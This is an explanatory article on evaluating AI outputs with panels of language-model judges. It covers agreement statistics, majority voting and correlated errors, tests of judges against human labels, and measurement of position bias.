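# Grading AI outputs with several language-model judges: biases, protocols and ways of combining verdicts

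## How language models grade outputs, and why evaluators combine several

A language-model judge is a large language model that an evaluator instructs to grade the output of another model or system. Evaluators use judges when no simple program can check the answer, for instance to decide whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user is safe. Several judges that grade the same items form a panel, which much of the literature calls a jury.

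### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives a prompt with the task, the output that a system produced for it, and the criteria for grading. Some prompts also contain a reference answer, which the evaluator already knows to be correct. Here is an invented prompt for checking a shop's customer-service assistant:

> Task: A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes.
>
> Reference answer: 30 days from delivery.
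>
> Output to grade: "You can return the shoes within 30 days of ordering them."
>
> Criteria: Pass the output only if everything in it agrees with the reference answer. Ignore tone and length. Give one sentence of reasoning, then write PASS or FAIL.

A judge might respond, "The output counts the 30 days from the order, but the reference counts them from delivery. FAIL." The evaluator's software then records the last word as the verdict. With different instructions, the same model could return a score, say from 1 to 10, or a preference between two outputs.

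In pointwise grading, the judge grades one output by itself. In pairwise grading, it receives two outputs for the same task and names the better one or declares a tie. Suppose a second assistant tells the customer that they have 90 days. Both replies are wrong, so a pointwise judge should fail both. A pairwise judge will probably still name a winner, because 30 days from the order is closer to the shop's policy. The shop learns which assistant did better, but not whether either reply was fit to send.

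Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, observed something similar with real judges. Two small OpenAI models graded 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times in each format. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet both judges still picked winners. Pointwise scores show the margin between two responses, which a pairwise win does not. An evaluator can convert these scores into preferences by letting the higher score win, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. Pointwise grading also needs fewer judgments when there are many systems, since n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine systems and 190 for twenty. However, a coarse score can miss small differences.

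A judge is defined by its setup as well as its model. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words) and pass threshold as one instrument, and applies validation to that whole instrument. The prompt alone can matter a good deal. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, although these were close pairs, where a small change is most likely to affect the verdict.

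### Where the practice came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and much of its method. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Older automatic measures counted the words an output shared with a reference text, which works badly when many different answers are good. Human graders were slow and expensive. A language-model judge is fast and gives reasons a person can read.

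A comparison with human experts persuaded people that language models could grade outputs. GPT-4 chose the same reply as an expert in 85% of cases, while two experts agreed in 81%. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two replies swapped places. When both are included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts.

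Judges then spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used language-model judges. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judges against people. To produce these counts, three open-weight models read each paper, a majority vote settled the yes-or-no questions, and another model then checked the results. Companies also use judges for regression testing, safety audits and capability benchmarks, according to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026).

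### Measuring agreement

To find out how good a judge is, the evaluator compares its verdicts with human labels, meaning people's verdicts on the same items. For pass-or-fail grading the basic measures are these:

- Accuracy: the share of all items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label.
- Sensitivity: the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
- Specificity: the share of bad outputs that the judge fails.

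Accuracy can mislead when most outputs are good. If 90 outputs in 100 are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a specificity of zero.

Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person grade the same 100 outputs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
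|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of the 100 outputs, and each passes 80% of them. Two judges who passed outputs at random at that rate would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

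If the person's labels are correct, this judge has a sensitivity of 70/80, or 87.5%, and a specificity of 10/20, or 50%. What that costs in a comparison of two systems follows from a formula in Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*. Put in terms of good outputs, if a share x of a system's outputs is good, the judge will pass

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

of them. The difference that the judge reports between two systems is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a quantity known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.375, so a true gap of 20 percentage points shows up as 7.5. That assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. (J equals kappa in this example only because the judge and the person pass the same number of outputs.)

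Kappa also depends on the share of good outputs in the set. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are good, but about 0.43 when 95% are good. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it does not change with that share. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had an accuracy of 85%. Another caught only 57% but had an accuracy of 90%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 compared with 0.75.

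They also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the evaluator wants to know who is right. That is a good reason to avoid kappa where the labels are certain. Where people disagree, kappa still offers a fair comparison, because the evaluator can also compute it between two people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators and used it as the standard for 54 judges.

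Scores and rankings need a different measure, rank correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Both range from −1 to 1. Neither measures whether the scores themselves match, so a judge that marks every answer two points too low can still have a perfect rank correlation with human scores.

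An evaluator should choose a measure of agreement according to whether the verdicts will be used to judge single outputs or to rank systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the users' votes on single comparisons (kappa 0.30), but it ranked the systems almost as the users did (tau 0.89), with 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. Many of its disagreements evidently cancelled out in the totals. GPT-6 Luna's disagreements did not cancel out, and it agreed poorly with users on both single comparisons (kappa 0.05) and the ranking (tau 0.17), with 15 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order.

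### Random error and bias

A judge may return different verdicts when it receives the same prompt twice, because language models normally pick their words partly at random. This is random error, and repetition reduces it. Bias is error that leans the same way each time, such as a preference for longer answers, and repetition leaves it in place. For the average of K scores from one judge, if the random errors are independent:

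mean squared error = bias² + variance / K

Yagubyan found that repeated scores for the same response varied randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the judge also scores half a point too high, a single score is typically off by about 0.78 points. Averaging nine scores reduces this error to 0.54, but no number of repeats can bring it below 0.5 because averaging doesn't remove the judge's bias.

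Pairwise verdicts vary as well. When Yagubyan had two judges repeat each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Setting the temperature (the randomness of word choice) to zero cut the variation to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Both judges are old and weak by current standards. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so the order may have caused some of the variation.

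A stable majority is only the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong. Repetition can still help somewhat. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs was closer to human labels than a typical single run. But repetition doesn't help when a judge's verdicts never vary. Han and Kim had their judges grade about 500 of the comparisons three times, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every one, so more repeats would not have changed its kappa of 0.30. Some of the remaining disagreement surely comes from the voters, since each comparison has only one user's vote.

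Adding a judge with different biases can help where asking the same judge again cannot. The usual argument for panels is that averaging over judges with different leanings offsets the bias of any one of them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) cites an early study of panels, *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga and colleagues (2024), for this argument.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The mathematical argument for majority votes is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For n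 voters it is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges the figure is about 90%. Below one half the effect reverses: three judges who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

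Independence among judges is hard to achieve, even when none of them sees another's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a problem, make voters right or wrong together. The judges on a panel grade the same output, usually under the same prompt, and their developers trained them on much of the same text.

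Competent judges will of course often agree, simply because each tends to find the right answer, and that does no harm. For this reason statisticians usually state the assumption as conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one judge's verdict says nothing about another's. For good outputs,

P(A and B both pass | good) = P(A passes | good) × P(B passes | good)

and the same must hold for bad outputs.

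Even this weaker condition fails if some items are harder than others. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of the easy items, which make up 60% of the total, and on 40% of the hard items, which make up the rest. Every judge is still right 70% of the time overall. If the judges' errors are independent on each item, a majority of three is now right 72.4% of the time instead of 78.4%, and a majority of nine is right 70.6% of the time. The six extra judges make the panel worse because they are wrong more often than right on the hard items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a general dilemma. The more circumstances one holds fixed to make voters independent, the more likely they are to be wrong more often than right in some of those circumstances.

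The judges on real panels are far from independent. Han and Kim had three low-cost judges from different companies each pick a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three went against the user's vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with users had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. The gap overstates the judges' shared errors, because an eccentric vote makes all three count as wrong at once, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

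High agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep to the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96.3% of the responses to which both gave valid grades, with a kappa of 0.942. Even so, three people labeled 1,000 responses, and *SciIntBench* compared each judge with their consensus.

### The steps of an evaluation with several judges

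The work usually runs in this order, with some going back:

1. Decide what the judges are to grade, and write the question, the scale and the rubric (the criteria that tell a judge what to reward and penalise).
2. Have people label a sample of the outputs.
3. Run each candidate judge on that sample and compare its verdicts with the labels.
4. Test each judge for bias, including bias towards its own outputs.
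5. Revise the instructions where the tests show a fault, and test again on labelled items that played no part in the revision.
6. Choose the panel, looking at which errors the judges share as well as how accurate each one is.
7. Fix the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several verdicts into one, before seeing the results.
8. Grade the full set and keep every judge's verdict separately.
9. Send doubtful items to people, and use human labels to correct the final score.

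## Testing a judge against human labels

The agreement between a judge and human labels means little until the evaluator knows how well people agree with one another.

### Sampling outputs and collecting labels

The human-labelled sample should resemble the outputs the judge will later grade, with the same kinds of task, the same systems and the full range of quality. A good result on a public benchmark is a poor substitute, because a judge can do well on one task and badly on another.

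A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a judge's agreement with human labels. If a judge matches the human label on 80 of 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement runs from about 71% to 87%. With the same agreement rate on 400 outputs, the interval is 76% to 84%. Specificity is harder to estimate precisely because only bad outputs count towards it. If a judge correctly fails 10 of 20 bad outputs, its true specificity could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Where bad outputs are rare, the evaluator can add more of them to the sample. Accuracy and kappa will then differ from their values on the real mix of outputs, but sensitivity and specificity remain usable.

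Several people should label each output, working separately and following the same instructions as the judge. With only one human label per output, nobody can tell a judge's mistake from a person's. Both statistical tests below need at least three people.

Most evaluators then report the raw share of verdicts that match the human labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue that this share overstates how well a judge tells good outputs from bad, because unlike kappa it includes agreement by chance.

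### The human ceiling

Suppose three people each label pass-or-fail outputs correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68% of outputs (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect judge would agree with each person on 80% of outputs, so an evaluator who required 90% agreement would reject the perfect judge. The majority label is correct on 89.6% of outputs, so it is a better standard than any one person's label.

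The rate at which people agree with each other is called the human ceiling, although a judge can exceed it, as the perfect judge does here. Comparing each person with a majority that includes their own vote inflates their score. In the same example, each person matches the three-person majority on 84% of outputs, but an equally accurate judge would match it on only 74%. A fair comparison leaves one person out and measures both that person and the judge against the others.

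Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) calculated leave-one-out ceilings in this way in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On PandaLM, a set of paired replies to general instructions, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 and the humans 0.920, so judges still had considerable room to improve. On 200 technical answers from the Judge's Verdict benchmark, the best judge reached 0.620 and the humans only 0.562. The benchmark's creators had found much higher average agreement between annotators, 0.801, so it is safer to measure the ceiling on the items being graded than to rely on a published figure.

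### The alternative annotator test

A ceiling gives the evaluator something to compare with, but no rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed such a rule. At least three people label a sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the test then runs as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. Call her Ana.
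2. For each item, compute how well Ana's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the judge's label matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores (the root mean squared error), where smaller is better.
3. Compute ρ(judge), the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and ρ(Ana), the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
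4. Test the null hypothesis ρ(judge) ≤ ρ(Ana) − ε against the alternative ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε, using a paired t-test. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests (with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false rejections to 5%).
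6. Count the annotators for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis. The judge passes if they make up at least half of the group. Calderon and colleagues call this share the winning rate, ω.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the others better than Ana does on 12, Ana does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Then ρ(judge) is 0.82 and ρ(Ana) is 0.88. The standard error of the difference is about 0.055, so

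t = (0.88 − 0.82 − ε) / 0.055

If Ana is an expert, ε is 0.2 and t is about −2.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the judge wins. If she is a crowd-worker, ε is 0.1 and the same labels give a t of about −0.7 and a p-value of about 0.23, so the judge doesn't win.

A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The margin, ε, is widest for experts because their time costs the most. That seems backwards for a safety evaluation, so an evaluator may prefer a smaller ε or a stricter winning-rate threshold, which Calderon and colleagues allow for high-stakes work.

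They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and small Llama and Mistral models. With a plain prompt, the winning rate reached 0.5 in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset (two of the models couldn't process images). At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. When four labelled examples were added to the prompt, at least one model also passed on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions on which GPT-4's results first persuaded people that models could judge. That may be partly because only about two experts on average labelled each MT-Bench item, so setting one aside leaves only one to compare with.

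Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process them passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On chatbot replies to queer teenagers, every model passed when grading sensitivity, and all failed on four of the other nine criteria. If a rubric has several criteria, the evaluator should test the judge on each one.

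A judge needed fewer than 100 items to pass in most cases with ε at 0.2, and 100 to 150 with ε at 0.1.

### When no two people label the same items

The test needs a fixed group of annotators who label the same items. Crowd-workers often label a few items each and leave, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and replaces one of them at random with the judge's. It measures agreement among the three labels before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters and missing labels. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement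 (1 − alpha) is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a prompt that told them to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt. The second figure is slightly inflated because it takes the best of up to five attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, more than any other model. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 items to pass.

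Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task. Every text judge passed the test on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness, whose human labellers agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90). Replacing one of their labels with a judge's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. A task can therefore be well defined enough for people to agree on and still be hard for a model.

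One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Replacing one judge with another

Developers retire old models and release new ones, so sooner or later an evaluator has to change judges. If the scores then move, the new judge may be more accurate, or it may have different biases, or the software may be reading its verdicts differently. Yang, Hou and Yang tested eight judges to see what an upgrade buys. Four were Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. They also ran GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human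 labels:

| Dataset | Items | Best judge | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs built to mislead a judge) | 419 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 1,997 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| Judge's Verdict (answers on a three-level scale) | 200 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.530 |

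No judge came first everywhere. A model nearly twenty times larger did much better on LLMBar and no better on PandaLM.

Yang, Hou and Yang compared neighbouring models with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. After correction for 18 such tests, only the upgrade from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant. It raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617 on LLMBar and was also significant on Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of those differences was significant even before correction. A few hundred items are too few to detect a gain that small, so the newer releases may be slightly better, but an evaluator has no reason to assume that they are.

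The remedy is to keep the labelled sample and run the old and new judges on it side by side. Yang, Hou and Yang also list what a report on any judge should disclose:

- how many items were valid, how many verdicts the software could read, and how it treated ties;
- what the software recorded when it couldn't read a verdict;
- how often verdicts changed when the two outputs swapped places, or when one of them gained some meaningless padding;
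- for a panel, the error correlation between judges as well as their number;
- for judges that debate, the raw responses and the verdicts from every round;
- paired significance tests, corrected for their number, and confidence intervals.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit from Google. The evaluator first runs the judge several times on the same output; large swings in the score suggest an ambiguous rubric. The evaluator then measures the judge's agreement with human experts, correcting for chance. Finally, separate judges grade separate criteria, and at least two different models grade the same output. Google suggests that consensus between models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but human labels are still needed even when the models agree.

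### A task on which judges fall short

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. These proposals are hard for people to label too, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

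The researchers' initial preferences between two proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Discussion and confidence seem to have helped only in combination. Agreement was 59% for strong confidence before discussion and 49% after discussion regardless of confidence, though the groups were small.

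The benchmark is limited to 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the weakest about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance, and the other models all scored within that range.

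The judges failed partly because they dwelled on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

The human agreement figure is less reliable than it looks. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. They think this slightly understates human agreement. Each researcher also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post of *TASTE* doubted that the resources allowed for a considered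 opinion. The benchmark also contains only clear preferences, so it doesn't measure how well a judge does on close calls, where the researchers themselves disagreed.

### When the human labels are in doubt

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of testing judges against human labels. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but this supports the judge only if the human scores measure what they should, which often nobody has checked. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found vague instructions and no common definitions of the criteria.

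SummEval, a standard dataset for validating judges, is their main example. Its annotators rated the fluency of five summaries side by side, on a scale from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Of three later papers that tested judges on it, only one gave its judge that definition. One used a scale from 1 to 3 and another a scale from 1 to 100, and none had the judge rate five summaries together. Because the judges and annotators did different tasks, the correlation between their scores is hard to interpret. The difference in tasks may also explain why four labelled examples helped on SummEval in the alternative annotator test. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the annotators'.

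Evaluators can answer this part of the objection by working more carefully. They can give the judge and the annotators the same definitions and scale, and report how the labels were produced. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers guiding questions for that purpose. The TASTE discussions suggest that such care would resolve only some disagreements. Baig and colleagues classified the transcripts and attributed about 37% of the disagreements to things that better preparation might fix: a misread proposal, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work. They attributed another 44% to different expectations about how AI systems behave or different views of what makes research valuable, which rewording the instructions will not remove.

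Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such disagreement is information. On questions like what counts as hate speech, judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so an evaluator who replaces people with judges may miss a real division of opinion. The alternative annotator test doesn't guard against this, because for categorical labels the ideal judge under its rules always predicts the majority label. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a judge which followed the larger group usually passed. For such cases, they propose either running the test separately within each group or adding a rule that fails a judge which makes the labels agree more than people do.

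Low human agreement can also make a pass uninformative. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated images, videos or voices, human alpha was below 0.2, and for voices it was 0.01. Judges can pass on these datasets because they can hardly lower agreement that is already so low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. An evaluator who finds agreement that low should first check the instructions and the choice of annotators. If neither explains it, the question may have no answer that people agree on.

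People and judges may make the same mistake, for instance by taking confident writing for correct writing. Comparing the judge with human labels cannot detect this, however many people take part. If a later outcome reveals the quality of an output, the evaluator can compare the judge's verdict with that outcome instead. For research judgment, Baig and colleagues cite earlier work that used citation counts, publication or experimental results.

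## Measuring and reducing bias from order, length and formatting

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how often the judge is wrong, but seldom why. An evaluator can test whether order, length or formatting affects the verdicts by changing one of them, keeping the content the same, and running the judge again. Most of these tests need no human labels, so the evaluator can easily repeat them whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

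### Two measures of position bias

To test for position bias, the evaluator shows the judge each pair of outputs twice, swapping their order the second time. A consistent judge picks the same output both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge instead picks the same position both times, whether first or second.

The other common measure is the net position preference: how far the first slot's share of all verdicts lies from 50%. Leaving ties aside, let F be the share of pairs on which the first slot wins both times, and S the share on which the second slot does. Then

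flip rate = F + S

first slot's share of verdicts = 50% + (F − S) / 2

Flips in opposite directions add up in the first formula and cancel in the second. If a judge flips on 20 pairs in 100, ten towards each slot, the first slot wins half of the verdicts and the net preference is zero. If all 20 flips favour the first slot, it wins 60% of the verdicts.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the direction of each flip. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs, with no ties allowed. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

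| Judge | Place of article | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Flip rate | First slot's share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
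| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

With the article after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on almost a quarter of the pairs, but its verdicts were split almost evenly between the slots, so an evaluator who looked only at the last column would have found no bias. The direction of a judge's bias can also change with the position of the article. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article reversed the preference of three of the four judges.

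The net preference measures how much a system would gain from always appearing in the same slot, and the flip rate measures how many single verdicts depend on the order. Norman and colleagues found the same contrast on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4-mini had a net preference of only 0.013 but flipped on 13.7% of pairs, while Qwen 3 8B had a net preference of 0.192 and flipped on 18.9%. Qwen's net preference is higher than the formula allows for that flip rate, so they probably handled ties or the scale differently. Their recommended validation protocol requires only the net preference, which would make GPT-5.4-mini look almost unbiased.

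Pooling several judges hides bias in the same way. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), judges chose the more plausible of two explanations for an event. When changing the order changed the verdict, 22 judges tended to switch to the first option and 7 to the second. The median judge switched to the first option in 61.5% of its changed verdicts, but the share was only 53.9% when all judges' changed verdicts were pooled.

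### How often judges flip

Some flips are random error rather than an effect of order. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on identical prompts at a per-item rate of 6% to 8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 3%. The evaluator should therefore also repeat the original order to measure how often the verdict changes without a swap. In Norman and colleagues' data, Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 had similar flip rates on MT-Bench, 18.9% and 18.1%. But Qwen's repeated verdicts matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so order must explain nearly all of its flips. MiniMax's matched 94.3% of the time, so chance probably explains some of its flips.

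Flips become more common on harder items. Across 17 judges, Norman and colleagues found an average flip rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But the rate fell for two of the strongest judges, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same Opus 4.6 did much worse when the two texts were more alike. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had a model plant one methodological flaw in each of a set of published machine-learning experiment designs, then asked judges to pick the sounder version. The median flaw changed only 2% of a text of about 1,050 words. Opus 4.6 was right in one order and wrong in the other on 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%), compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. The accuracy figures for the two best judges,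 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, imply rates between a sixth and a fifth. All these rates are higher than they would be on a random set of such pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models solved in both orders. Their human check also suggests that about 14% of the pairs contain no clear flaw.

When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but they ruled out lucky guesses by having a second model read the reasoning behind these correct verdicts. In 92% of Opus 4.6's cases, the reasoning had correctly identified the planted flaw. In the other order, judges often dismissed the same flaw as standard practice or gave more weight to something else.

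### Recording a tie or asking again

The easiest countermeasure is to randomise the order, so that no system benefits from always appearing in the same slot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for judges that ranked five responses at a time. The position bias was small, as the response in each slot was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where 20% would be neutral. Randomising reduces the bias in the totals, but a single verdict still depends on the order the judge saw.

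Pointwise grading avoids order bias because the judge scores each output separately, but it also prevents the judge from comparing outputs directly. When Ebadian and colleagues' judges scored each experiment separately, every judge became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the least, presumably because order bias had reduced its accuracy the most when it compared experiments directly.

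If the evaluator runs both orders and the verdicts differ, the usual rule is to record a tie. This loses nothing when ranking systems, because one win each adds up to the same score as two ties worth half a win each. For single comparisons, the rule's effect depends on whether real ties exist. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the rule with five judges on two benchmarks. People had called 24% of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons ties, and the rule raised every judge's agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points. In LLMBar one output is always clearly better, so every tie counts as an error, and the rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Part of that loss comes from counting every tie as an error, since picking a winner at random would have been right half the time. But an evaluator who knows that one output must be better still shouldn't record a tie.

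The alternative is to repeat the comparison several times in each order. Suppose X is better than Y, and the judge picks X 90% of the time when X comes first but only 30% of the time when it comes second. Judging once in each order then produces a tie 66% of the time. With ten calls in each order, X wins a majority 81% of the time and Y 7% of the time, and the remaining 12% are ties. The calls must be split evenly between the two orders, or the response that appears more often in the favoured position gains an advantage.

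Many judges vary too little between runs for repeated calls to settle a verdict that flips when the outputs are swapped. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 92.5% of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 80%. Ten more calls to such a judge in each order will usually produce ten votes for each output, so it makes more sense to ask a different judge or a person.

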